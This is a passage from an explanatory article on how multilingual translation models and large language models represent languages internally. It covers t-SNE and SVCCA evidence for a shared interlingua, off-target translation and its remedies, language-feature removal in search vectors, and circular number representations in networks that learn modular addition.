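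A model trained to translate between Portuguese and English and between English and Spanish scored 24.75 from Portuguese to Spanish, though it had seen no Portuguese–Spanish pairs in training. Two ordinary models that translated through English scored 30.91. From Spanish to Japanese, two unrelated languages, the zero-shot score was 9.14, while translating through English scored 18.00.

### Japanese, Korean and English in one picture

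For their best-known example, Johnson and colleagues used a model they had trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean, in both directions. Its training data contained no Japanese–Korean sentence pairs. From a database of human translations, they took 74 English sentences that had both a Japanese and a Korean version, which gave 74 triples with the same meaning. The model translated each sentence of a triple into the other two languages, producing 444 translations in all. The third of these that were between Japanese and Korean were zero-shot.

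They recorded the context vector at every step of every translation, 9,978 vectors in total, and reduced them to three dimensions with t-SNE in the Embedding Projector. Each point is one decoding step, not a whole sentence. Lines connect the steps of the same translation, so each translation appears as a strand.

In the first view, points from the same triple share a colour, and the strands form well-defined clusters of a single colour. A close-up shows one cluster containing the translations of "The stratosphere extends from about 10km to about 50km in altitude." When the points are coloured by source language instead, English, Japanese and Korean all appear within that cluster.

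Johnson and colleagues called this strong visual evidence of a shared representation. Google's announcement, *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Schuster, Johnson and Thorat, 2016), concluded from the picture that the network must be encoding something about the meaning of the sentence, and not just memorising phrase-to-phrase translations. It also called the clusters "a sign of existence of an interlingua". The second claim is much stronger, since a network can encode meaning and still represent each language differently.

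### What the clusters can establish

Some of the grouping would appear in almost any translation model. Within a group, the inputs for English-to-Japanese and English-to-Korean translation contain the same English sentence and differ only in the target-language token, so the encoder states are likely to be similar whatever the model has learned about meaning. Even a model that represented its three source languages completely separately would tend to produce three pairs of neighbouring strands for each triple.

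We can't rule this out from the view coloured by triple. Three separate pairs of strands in the same colour would also look like single-colour clusters, and with 74 colours it is hard to see whether a colour occurs in one place or three. The close-up is better evidence, because all three source languages lie within the stratosphere cluster. Johnson and colleagues also report that the clusters generally combined different source and target languages, but give no count. They could have counted, in the original space, how often a vector's nearest neighbour from another source language belonged to the same triple. t-SNE couldn't have distorted that count.

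The stratosphere sentence is also a favourable example. Johnson and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that numbers, dates and names often appear in the same characters in Japanese and Korean text. "10km" and "50km" were probably made of the same word pieces in all three languages, which would bring parts of the strands together even in a model that only matched spelling. A sentence without numbers or names would be a harder test.

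Even a cluster due entirely to meaning only shows that its members are closer to one another than to the other points, which here came from 73 sentences about other things. A Japanese and a Korean sentence about the stratosphere could have quite different vectors and still be neighbours. The picture supports the weaker conclusion that differences in meaning often outweighed differences in source language in this model. But an interlingua would require the differences between languages to be absent, or nearly so, and t-SNE can't show that.

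The colours don't show the target language either. The token specifying that language goes into the encoder, and the decoder has no other source for it, so some of the encoder's output must depend on the target. Johnson and colleagues also tried blending the tokens for two target languages in varying proportions. The output usually switched languages when the blend was around half and half. They suggested that the decoder attends less to the token as it goes on, and relies on the words it has already written. If so, the target language might affect only a few of the context vectors, which would be easy to miss among 9,978 points. Colouring the points by target language would have been a simple check.

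The zero-shot scores are also evidence against a complete interlingua. Translating from Spanish to Japanese through English nearly doubled the score of translating directly. If the encoder computed identical states for a Spanish sentence and its English translation, the decoder would write the same Japanese for both, and the detour through English could only lose quality. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) describes a model with an extra component between encoder and decoder that is designed to produce vectors independent of either language. This model significantly outperformed the shared design at zero-shot translation between French and Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and Spanish and French. If the shared design had already learned an interlingua, adding one should have made little difference. Johnson and colleagues also found less tidy pictures for other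 models, including one in which many zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish formed a separate region.

### Comparing 103 languages

Three years later, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, also at Google, examined a much larger model. It translated between English and 102 other languages, and had learned from more than 25 billion sentence pairs. They ran about 3,000 sentences through it, each available in every language, and computed a similarity score for each pair of languages with *singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA). The method has four steps:

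1. Average the states over each sentence, so that each language has a table with one row per sentence.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, to each table and keep the directions that hold 99% of the variance. Call the reduced tables $X$ and $Y$.
3. Find a direction $a$ in the first table and a direction $b$ in the second such that the sentences' positions along them correlate as strongly as possible. Then find the next pair of directions, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on until the directions run out.
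4. Take the mean of the correlations $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_k$.

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}(Xa,\,Yb),\qquad \text{SVCCA}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

Suppose three English sentences are at positions 1, 2 and 4 along some direction, and their Turkish versions are at 12, 14 and 18. Each Turkish position is twice the English one plus 10, so the correlation is 1, even though every Turkish sentence is far from its English equivalent. SVCCA measures whether the sentences of two languages form the same pattern, but not whether they are in the same place. Two languages with a perfect score could still appear as separate clusters in a t-SNE plot.

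Kudugunta and colleagues then used the scores to draw a map with one point per language. Slavic languages gathered in one area, Germanic and Romance languages in another, and Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages in a third. Within the Slavic group, the layout followed the smaller branches of the family tree. Shared spelling could explain part of this, but apparently not all of it. The Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian text in Roman letters, so they shared no word pieces, yet they were each other's nearest neighbours from the start and nearly coincided at the top of the encoder. Grouping by script was visible near the input and weakened in later layers. Kudugunta and colleagues warn that the causes are hard to separate, because languages with the same script may also belong to the same political bloc, which affects what people write about online. Script may matter more in other kinds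 of model. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that it does in language models, for the individual units that respond to particular languages.

When the model translated into English, the encoder's representations of the source languages became more similar from layer to layer. This trend is consistent with an interlingua, but even in the top layer the languages were "far from perfectly aligned", and related languages remained closer than unrelated ones.

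Translation out of English tests whether the target language affects the representations, which the colours in the 2016 picture didn't show. The source sentences were identical and only the target-language token changed, but the sentences' representations moved further apart by target language as they went up the encoder. Kudugunta and colleagues repeated the comparison with individual tokens instead of sentence averages and saw the same divergence, except at the top layer. They suspected that the exception was an artefact of the token method, but didn't confirm it.

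The scores were also related to translation quality. When Kudugunta and colleagues trained the finished model further on a single language pair, the languages whose representations changed the most also tended to lose the most BLEU. Representations hardly changed for languages with plenty of training data, such as German and Chinese, or for languages closely related to the one in the extra training.

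### Grouping by meaning and by target language

Other researchers used both methods on translation models and disagreed about the results. Those who used t-SNE tended to report that encoders align sentences by meaning, whatever the language, while those who used SVCCA tended to report that encoders group sentences by target language. In *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024) argued that both groups lacked a reference point, because judging how "English" a representation is requires knowing what the model computes for English alone. They obtained this by having the model translate a sentence into the language it was already in, which the model had never done in training. It did this well, scoring 73.49 from English to English compared with 44.04 from German to English.

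As a German sentence was translated into English, its representation grew steadily more similar to that of the English sentence translated into English. By the last two of the encoder's six layers, the target language had become the main influence on the representation. Two sentences from different source languages with the same target language had more similar representations than one source sentence with two different target languages.

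Qu and colleagues concluded that the encoder moves a sentence into a region that belongs to the target language, and that sentences from different source languages line up by meaning within that region. A t-SNE plot therefore shows clusters of meaning when all the translations go into English, but clusters of target languages when the translations go into several languages. Neither plot is wrong, but the result depends on which translations the researcher chooses.

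The Japanese–Korean–English picture doesn't quite fit this account, because translations into different languages shared clusters there. Either the type of network or the number of languages could explain the difference. That model was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one piece at a time, and it had learned only three languages, whereas Qu and colleagues studied transformers that had learned many more.

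### Do languages merge inside large language models?

Large language models can also translate, but most have no separate encoder. A single stack of layers processes the prompt and generates the answer, so the question is whether different languages share a representation at some depth in the stack.

Several pictures suggest that a model represents different languages similarly in its middle layers. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) ran 1,000 questions in each of five languages through LLaMA3-8B and plotted the hidden state of the last token on the first two principal components. English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean began in separate areas, moved together towards the middle layers and separated again near the output. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, but Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others.

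Tezuka and Inoue also checked the pattern in the original space. For each pair of languages, they compared a sentence's five nearest neighbours in one language with its translation's five nearest neighbours in the other. The overlap peaked in the middle layers. They then looked for neurons that push representations towards the shared region and switched off the 1,000 strongest, about 0.2% of the total. Sentences with the same meaning normally have more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences. Switching off those neurons sharply reduced this difference, but switching off 1,000 random neurons hardly changed it.

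*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* shows with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP that the mixing already described for the middle layers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct also appears in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the Llama model, the average cosine similarity between the Chinese and English versions of the same logic puzzles rose from 0.58 at the first layer to 0.85 at the thirteenth, then fell to 0.36 at the last. The researchers had put the answer options before the question to make the effect more pronounced, so the exact values depend on the format. Even at the peak, the two versions were not represented identically, since a similarity of 0.85 means an angle of about 32 degrees between their vectors.

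The merging looks even less complete when more languages are plotted. In *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) used t-SNE to plot 31 languages in the model Aya Expanse. In the middle layer, Chinese overlapped with French, and English and Russian overlapped with Indonesian, but some languages stayed outside the overlaps. The pattern held at four perplexity settings. Correlations between the activity of individual neurons, computed without projection, were strongest for pairs of languages with a lot of training data and for languages of the same family or region.

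Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs? Everywhere*, conclude that these features are represented throughout the model. They ran 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. At every layer, they averaged each sentence's hidden states and computed each language's centroid. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98 to 99% of the sentences were closest to their own language's centroid. If a layer had kept only the meaning, a sentence would be equally close to all three centroids. The result was similar for a second collection, of TED talks.

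They also trained a simple classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the averaged states. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Script clearly helped, since Thai, the only language in the data with its script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored only about 0.75. But script can't explain the result of the first experiment, because Spanish, Portuguese and French all use the Roman alphabet.

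### How languages can overlap and stay separable

A model with three coordinates can produce both sets of results, even though they look incompatible. Let the first two coordinates represent a sentence's meaning, each with a standard deviation of 5. Let the third represent its language, with +1 for every Spanish sentence and −1 for every Portuguese one. A sentence and its translation have the same first two coordinates.

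PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, which here are the two that encode meaning. They hold 98% of the variance, and in the resulting plot each Spanish sentence lies exactly on top of its Portuguese translation. A reader would wrongly conclude from this plot that the languages have merged. In the full space, the language centroids lie at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so every sentence is nearest to the centroid of its own language, and a probe could tell the languages apart without error.

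If we multiply the language coordinate by ten, language accounts for two thirds of the variance and the PCA plot splits into two clusters. The nearest-centroid result does not change.

| | Language coordinate ±1 | Language coordinate ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA plot | Languages coincide | Languages form two clusters |
| Share of variance due to language | 2% | 67% |
| Distance from a sentence to its translation | 2 | 20 |
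| Typical distance to another sentence in the same language | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences nearest to their own language's centroid | 100% | 100% |
| SVCCA score between the languages | 1 | 1 |

Real sentences in the same language don't all have the same value on a language axis, but this changes little. If Spanish sentences were scattered around +1 and Portuguese ones around −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 98% would still be nearest to their own language's centroid.

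Languages could therefore appear to merge and separate from layer to layer because the language component changes in size relative to everything else, without information about language disappearing in the middle layers and returning at the end. The pictures also depend on the choice of axes. Tezuka and Inoue used PCA, which selects axes by variance, without regard to language. Martins and Dunn plotted each sentence by its distances to the three language centroids, so their axes were bound to bring out any difference between languages. Even so, the clusters in their plot overlapped more at layer 8 than at layer 16, which agrees with the other pictures.

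Martins and Dunn go further and conclude that language remains the major factor in how the model organises sentences. The nearest-centroid percentages can't establish this, because the percentage is still 100 in the left-hand column of the table, where language accounts for only 2% of the variance. The distances in the third and fourth rows are more informative because they show directly whether a sentence is closer to its translation or to other sentences in its own language.

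The geometry shows that the results are compatible, but it may not account for all of the difference between the studies. Tezuka and Inoue used the last token of each question in a model with eight billion parameters, while Martins and Dunn averaged over all tokens in a model with one billion. An average includes every word of the sentence, so it probably preserves more traces of the language. Martins and Dunn also caution that they tested only one model.

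Another model, XLM-R, which learned to fill in missing words in 100 languages, provides direct evidence for this kind of geometry. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) plots hidden states from its sixth layer on three axes, one sensitive to language and two not. The languages are separate when the plot is viewed from the side, but from above the same points merge into a single ring, which reflects each token's position in the text.

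Chang and colleagues found a similar structure across 88 languages. Each language occupied its own region, but in the middle layers the regions had nearly the same shape and orientation once the researchers subtracted each language's mean vector. From layer six to layer eleven, the remaining difference between two languages was on average no greater than a five-degree rotation. The languages differed mostly by a shift in position, which affects the distance to a centroid but not SVCCA.

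### Does the model use the difference between languages?

Chang and colleagues tested whether language differences that a probe can detect affect a model's predictions. They moved XLM-R's representations from one language's mean to another's and replaced whatever lay outside the new language's region with that language's mean. The share of predicted tokens in the new language rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%.

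The same kind of shift works in models that write whole answers. In *CLaS-Bench*, adding the difference between two languages' mean vectors to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made it answer in the desired language. On a combined score for whether the answer is in the right language and relevant, this method averaged 84.5 out of 100 over 32 languages, compared with about 68 for asking for the language in the prompt.

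Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for a single direction that changes the language of a model's output. For each layer of the small model Qwen 3.5-2B, he computed 150 principal components and chose the one that best separated English from Chinese. This component may not be among the first two, so an ordinary PCA plot could miss it. At layer 18, moving the hidden states along it changed English answers into text with 99.4% Chinese characters. Moving them the same distance in a random direction produced 2.7%.

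Removing the axis had a different effect from pushing along it. When Srivastav deleted the axis from an early or middle layer, 89% of the characters in the model's answers to Chinese prompts were still Chinese. Deleting it at the last layer cut the share to 18%, and the model mostly answered in English. The middle layers evidently contain a direction that can change the output language, but the model doesn't depend on it there. The model may carry the same information along other directions, or recover it later from the prompt.

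The fallback to English raises the question of whether the shared middle region is really English. Tezuka and Inoue assumed that it was centred on English when they searched for their neurons. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared two ways of identifying the language of a hidden state. One fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's hidden states and checks which distribution a new state fits best. The other, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see which words it produces. Given the same hidden states, the logit lens identified English much more often, while the fitted distributions favoured the language of the prompt. A state can lie in the Turkish region and still yield English words if the output step is applied too early. The two methods disagreed most for moderately multilingual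 models such as Llama-3.1. For Apertus, the most multilingual of the models, both gave English little weight in the later layers.

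## How can a picture help locate a fault in a translation model?

Johnson and colleagues' Japanese–Korean–English picture was among their tidiest. A messier one, from a model for Portuguese, English and Spanish, is more useful for finding faults, because in it the translations that lay apart from the rest tended to be worse.

### A separate region of poor translations

This model was trained only on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish sentence pairs. A model trained this way scored 21.62 BLEU on zero-shot translation from Portuguese to Spanish, compared with 31.50 for a model trained directly on Portuguese–Spanish pairs. Johnson and colleagues took 153 sentences that existed in all three languages, translated each in the two trained directions and the zero-shot direction, and plotted the context vectors from the resulting 459 translations with t-SNE.

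Many of the zero-shot translations lay in a large region on the left that contained little else. Others lay on the right, among translations in the trained directions. The zero-shot translations on the left tended to have lower BLEU scores.

The decoder may translate some Portuguese sentences into Spanish poorly because their context vectors are unlike any in its training. But the picture alone can't establish that the vectors are unusual, because t-SNE can exaggerate both clusters and gaps. Johnson and colleagues therefore measured distances between translations in the original 1,024-dimensional space.

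Two translations rarely have the same number of word pieces, so their vectors don't pair up one to one. To get round this, the researchers joined each translation's vectors $y_0,\dots,y_{n-1}$ with straight lines. The result is a curve $\gamma$ that starts at the first vector at time 0 and reaches the last at time 1. To compare it with another translation's curve $\delta$, they averaged the distance between the two at $m$ evenly spaced times, from $t_1=0$ to $t_m=1$, where $m$ is the number of pieces in the longer translation:

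$$\text{dissimilarity}=\frac{\|\gamma(t_1)-\delta(t_1)\|+\dots+\|\gamma(t_m)-\delta(t_m)\|}{m}$$

Suppose the vectors had one dimension, with one translation at 0, 2, 4 and the other at 1, 3. Halfway along, the second curve is at 2. The three distances are 1, 0 and 1, so the dissimilarity is 0.67.

For each zero-shot translation, the researchers computed its dissimilarity to a translation of the same sentence in a trained direction. Dissimilarity had a correlation of −0.42 with BLEU, so translations farther from their trained counterparts tended to be worse. If the calculation included all 153 sentences, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.54 to −0.28, which makes a real relationship very likely. The calculation didn't use t-SNE, so the correlation can't be an artifact of it.

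Distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation in BLEU, so the relationship is too weak to judge single sentences. It is also unclear whether a large distance causes a poor translation or results from it. Each context vector depends on the words the decoder has already produced, so an early mistake could push later vectors away from their usual places. Long or unusual sentences could also both raise the distance and lower the score. Johnson and colleagues wrote that a definitive answer needed further investigation, and suggested looking for a more reliable measure that could predict translation quality during decoding.

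Adding the reverse directions, English to Portuguese and Spanish to English, to the training raised the zero-shot score to 24.75 with the same number of parameters. Brief further training on real Portuguese–Spanish pairs raised it to 31.77. Plots of those models would be a good test of the diagnosis. If it is right, the separate region should shrink as the score rises.

### Tracing one bad translation

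A separate region identifies a group of doubtful sentences, but doesn't show which part of the model makes the errors. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for following one translation through every stage. Its main example is a German sentence about the longest journeys beginning when it gets dark in the streets. The model omitted the word "dunkel" (dark) and wrote "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets".

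The tool stores the states that the model computes for a large set of training sentences, 50,000 in their setup. For any state in a new translation it lists the nearest stored ones, with the sentences they came from. The analyst then goes through the stages in order:

1. *Encoder.* Most of the twenty nearest neighbours of the state for "dunkel" come from similar uses of the word, so the encoder seems to have represented it correctly.
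2. *Decoder.* A two-dimensional projection places the states for "gets" and "streets" close together, and the two share neighbours. In the neighbouring sentences, the next word is often "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so these states fit the missing word.
3. *Attention.* After "gets", "dunkel" receives a very high weight.
4. *Prediction.* The model gives "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark", but the two are almost level.
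5. *Search.* The program builds the translation by *beam search*, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the best few after each word. "Dark" never appears among the ones it keeps.

Strobelt and colleagues concluded that the search was too narrow. The analyst can test this by clicking on "dark", which forces the model to use that word at that point. The model then completes the sentence correctly.

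Forcing the word shows that the model could finish the correct translation, which supports the first three steps. Blaming the search also requires comparing the total probabilities of the two finished sentences. If the correct one scores higher, a wider search could have found it, but if it scores lower, the model itself assigns the wrong sentence a higher probability.

The projection contributed little here. It drew attention to two neighbouring states, but the evidence came from the lists of neighbours, which the tool computes in the original space. The projection was more useful for another common fault, repetition. When an undertrained model repeated "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart", the plot clearly showed the path of its decoder states looping back to almost the same position.

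### Translations in the wrong language

Multilingual models also make a more obvious mistake called *off-target translation*, in which the output may be fluent but is in the wrong language. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a transformer to translate between English and ten other languages, then tested it on the 90 directions that don't involve English. According to a language detector, the output was in the wrong language 29% of the time on average, and 95% of the time from Turkish to Gujarati.

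English accounted for 77% of the errors, and another 15% were copies of the source sentence. A shortage of training data explained only some of the rest. The error rate was highest between two low-resource languages, at 50%, but the next highest was between two high-resource languages, at 27%. Directions with one language of each kind had rates of 21 to 23%.

This model, like Google's, had the target-language token in the encoder. Chen and colleagues suspected that the encoder wasn't passing information about the target language to the decoder clearly enough. To check, they ran the same French sentences through the encoder once for each target language, changing only the target token. They then pooled the output into one vector per sentence and plotted the vectors with t-SNE.

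The sentences to be translated into Turkish and Romanian formed tight clusters. Those to be translated into languages with large or moderate amounts of data were mixed with each other and with those to be translated into English. Romanian and Turkish also had the lowest off-target rates of any target language, at 9% and 14% averaged over all source languages. Chen and colleagues concluded that the decoder cannot identify the target language from a representation in the mixed area. It has learned to produce English far more often than any other language, so English is the most likely output.

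Only 28% of the translations from French were off-target, so the decoder produced the right language for most sentences, including many in the mixed area. The encoder's output must therefore have contained information about the target language. The overlap suggests that the target language affected the vectors much less than the content of the sentences did. A decoder could sometimes miss such a small difference. A probe trained to recognise the target language from the same vectors would have shown how much of this information they contained.

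### From the picture to a remedy

The picture did not explain the mixing, so Chen and colleagues compared the languages' vocabularies. The model used a single vocabulary of word pieces for all of them, so a piece such as "de" was the same token in French and Romanian. They trained a new model on equal amounts of data for each language, leaving out the three languages with too little. They then measured how much the token frequencies of each pair differed, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure that t-SNE minimises. The off-target rate was higher for pairs with more similar token frequencies. The correlation between divergence and off-target rate averaged −0.77 over the source languages, though each source had only six zero-shot targets.

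When French and Romanian share a token such as "de", and it is correct in both, the model can predict it without using the target-language token, so training does less to make the encoder pass on that target-language token. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting every shared token into a separate one for each language.

| Model | Parameters | Wrong language | Zero-shot BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
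| Shared vocabulary | 308 million | 29% | 10.2 |
| Separate vocabularies in the decoder | 515 million | 5% | 12.4 |
| Separate vocabularies in encoder and decoder | 722 million | 84% | 2.1 |
| Partly separate vocabulary in the decoder | 308 million | 8% | 12.1 |
| Shared vocabulary, with back-translation | 308 million | 1% | 16.4 |

Separating the decoder's vocabularies cut the rate from 29% to 5%. In a new t-SNE plot of the French sentences, the target languages were separate and the mixed area had disappeared.

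Separating the encoder's vocabularies as well had the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut, because every non-English sentence in the training data has an English translation. If every source token identifies its language, the model can learn to translate anything non-English into English and ignore the target token. This explanation fits the 84%, but they didn't test it separately. If it is right, the picture should show the same French sentence with nearly the same vector whatever the target language.

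The method in the fourth row splits only the tokens that are frequent in two languages. Its vocabulary has 54,000 shared tokens and 10,000 language-specific ones, so the model is no larger than the original. The off-target rate was 33% with the shared tokens alone and 8% with the language-specific tokens added, so the added tokens were responsible for the drop. Translation to and from English was as good as before.

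Producing the right language recovered only part of the lost quality. *Back-translation*, where the model translates English sentences into the other languages to make training pairs for the missing directions, raised BLEU to 16.4, but it took 24 days of GPU time and lowered the scores for translation out of English. The vocabulary is only one cause of the problem. On a larger collection, tested in 42 languages, the partly separate vocabulary reduced the off-target rate from 72% to 58%, but BLEU stayed near 2.

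The picture supported a suspicion about where the fault was and made it easy to compare the model before and after the change. It didn't identify the vocabulary as a cause, and someone who relied on it alone might have tried to repair the encoder. Only the retrained models showed that shared tokens in the decoder were a cause. Retraining didn't test the link between the clusters and the correct languages, which appeared together but could each have appeared without the other.

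### Where the target language enters, and other remedies

Qu and colleagues mapped the SVCCA similarities between translations from English into different languages at each layer of the encoder, not just the last. The target languages already grouped by family at the first layer, and the groups grew more distinct at higher layers. At the final layer, t-SNE plots showed translations from English in separate regions for each target, while zero-shot translations were mixed together around the translations into English. The target language therefore affects the representation from the start, but in untrained directions it doesn't move a sentence far enough from English.

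They tested this by adding a learned vector for the target language at the fifth of six encoder layers. Zero-shot BLEU rose from 24.65 to 26.09 on European Parliament text and from 5.04 to 7.92 on OPUS-100, a larger and more varied collection. After making a second change, to the decoder, they compared the gains for individual language pairs. For targets other than English, BLEU rose most where the new model had untangled the languages most, with an average correlation of 0.77. For translation into English the correlation was −0.09, as expected if tangling with English is harmless when English is the target.

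The position of the language token also matters. In *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained models that differed only in which tokens they received and where. The table gives the percentage of zero-shot outputs in the wrong language on three data sets.

| Tokens | IWSLT17 | Europarl | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target token in the encoder | 9% | 1% | 13% |
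| Target token in the decoder | 30% | 1% | 58% |
| Source and target tokens in the encoder | 94% | 80% | 65% |
| Source token in the encoder, target token in the decoder | 49% | 2% | 77% |

In the trained directions, the four versions scored within 0.3 BLEU of one another on each data set, so ordinary testing would have missed the fault. Adding a source token to the encoder severely hurt translation when the target token was there too. The shortcut that Chen and colleagues proposed could explain this, because the source token also indicates when the output should be English. But on Europarl the last version also received a source token and nearly always produced the right language, so the shortcut isn't inevitable.

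Wu and colleagues also drew t-SNE density plots of sentences in five languages being translated into Chinese. The languages overlapped almost perfectly when the target token was in the encoder, but not in the other three versions. This overlap is a good sign because the target is always Chinese, so the model can safely discard much of what differs between the source languages. Overlap was a bad sign in the plot of French sentences because the target varied there, and the model has to keep track of the target.

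In *Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information*, Liu, Niehues and colleagues (2020) put the target token in the decoder and tried to make the encoder's output independent of language. They attributed its dependence on language to word order. Each step in a transformer adds its result to its input, which ties the first output vector to the first word, and so on. The vectors for "a big cat" and "un gato grande" therefore come out in different orders, even if matching words have identical representations. Liu and colleagues removed this addition from the attention step of one middle encoder layer. On one version of the Europarl data, zero-shot BLEU rose from 8.2 to 26.7, almost matching the 27.1 achieved by translating through English.

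They checked the mechanism with probes instead of pictures. After the change, a classifier's accuracy at recovering a word's position in the sentence from the encoder output fell from 85% to 23%. A language classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 70%, so a large improvement in translation didn't require the languages to become indistinguishable. The gain depends heavily on the starting point, however. When Qu and colleagues tried the same change on a model that had the target token in its encoder and already scored 24.65, the score rose by only 1.24 points.

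Gu and Feng (2022), in *Improving Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation with Universal Representations and Cross-Mappings*, trained a model with one penalty for distance between the encoder's outputs for a sentence and its translation, and another for inconsistent predictions from the two. In t-SNE plots, German, Italian and Dutch formed separate clusters in the ordinary model and were closer together in the new one. Yet on that data set, 93.2% of the ordinary model's translations were already in the right language, compared with 94.0% of the new model's. On a more varied data set, which they didn't plot, the figure rose from 74% to 87%. Separate clusters of source languages are therefore not a reliable sign that a model translates into the wrong language.

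### Removing language from search vectors

In multilingual search, separation by language can itself be the fault. A search system compares the vector of a question with the vectors of stored passages and returns the closest. If the vectors reflect language as well as meaning, the system may rank irrelevant Chinese passages above an English one that answers a Chinese question.

In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) correct the vectors after the model has produced them. They train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of multilingual-e5-large, a model for comparing texts, and look for features that are active in at least 99.9% of the texts in a language. They set those features to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary vector of 1,024 numbers. A company can apply this method to an existing database without processing the original texts again.

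Their main test used 9,000 questions in ten languages and a pool of 4,880 passages. Each question had ten correct passages, one per language. They scored the top 20 results with nDCG, which gives more credit for correct results near the top:

$$\text{nDCG@20}=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if result $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is the value of the sum for a perfect ranking. If there are two correct passages, at ranks 1 and 3, the sum is 1.5 and $I$ is 1.63, so the score is 0.92.

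| Vectors | nDCG@20, all languages | nDCG@20, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 0.340 |
| Passed through the autoencoder, nothing removed | 0.541 | 0.346 |
| Language features removed | 0.653 | 0.695 |

For Chinese questions, the original system returned an average of 17.4 wrong passages in the top 20, 17.0 of them in Chinese. After the edit, it returned an average of 13.2 wrong passages, 5.3 of them in Chinese. The autoencoder alone had almost no effect, as the middle row of the table shows.

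Kim and colleagues present three t-SNE plots alongside these scores. The original vectors form separate regions by language. Vectors rebuilt from only the features marked for removal are, if anything, more clearly separated. After the edit, vectors from different languages mix. Kim and colleagues interpret the plots only qualitatively because each comes from a separate t-SNE run, so distances can't be compared between plots.

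The plots agree with the scores but couldn't replace them, because vectors stripped of all useful information would also mix. The method comes close to stripping out that information if the threshold is slightly too low. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.7% reduces the average score to 0.482, below that of the original vectors, and lowering it to 99.5% reduces the score to 0.087. A language's score may also barely improve even when the vectors mix. For Russian questions, it rose only from 0.274 to 0.277.

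Further tests make the explanation less certain than the plots suggest. When Kim and colleagues removed only the features frequent in a single language, the score fell to 0.518. The gain came from also removing features frequent in several languages, which they think reflect shared scripts or ways of splitting words. Such features can't identify one language by themselves, so "language identity" may be too narrow a name for what the edit removes. With a second model, jina-embeddings-v3, the edit raised the average only from 0.540 to 0.543.

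## What have pictures revealed about how networks compute?

The t-SNE plots of translation models showed which sentences clustered together, but the shapes of the clusters had no particular meaning. In some other networks, the points form a regular shape that suggests how the network calculates. Researchers have tested these ideas by intervening on circles of numbers in small arithmetic networks, circles of weekdays and months in language models, and a coiled curve on which a language model tracks the length of a line of text.

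### Numbers on a circle

In addition modulo 12, numbers start again from 0 after 11, like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks that learn this kind of addition often show *grokking*, meaning they first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to solve new ones.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 53. The network learned a 256-entry input vector for each number from 0 to 52, and they plotted these 53 vectors on their first two principal components at several stages of training. At first the network answered every training example correctly but failed on the rest, and neither PCA nor t-SNE showed any structure. Once it also answered the unseen examples perfectly, the PCA plot showed a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition, including this one,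 that report such circles.

Liu and colleagues warned that any projection can miss structure, so the early plots don't prove that there was none. They made a firmer prediction for a simpler network, which adds the two input vectors and passes on only the sum. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 must also answer 14 for 5 + 9. The accuracy they calculated from such equal sums was close to the network's real accuracy on ordinary addition.

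### Addition as rotation

A circle suits addition modulo $n$ because a full turn leads back to the start. Each number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a=360°\times a/n$. When $n=12$, the number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The two angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, the angle for 2.

A network works with coordinates, but it can add the angles by multiplying the coordinates:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
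$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

The angle for 9 has cosine 0 and sine −1, and the angle for 5 has cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. For the sum, the formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. To choose an answer, the network can give each candidate $c$ the score $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

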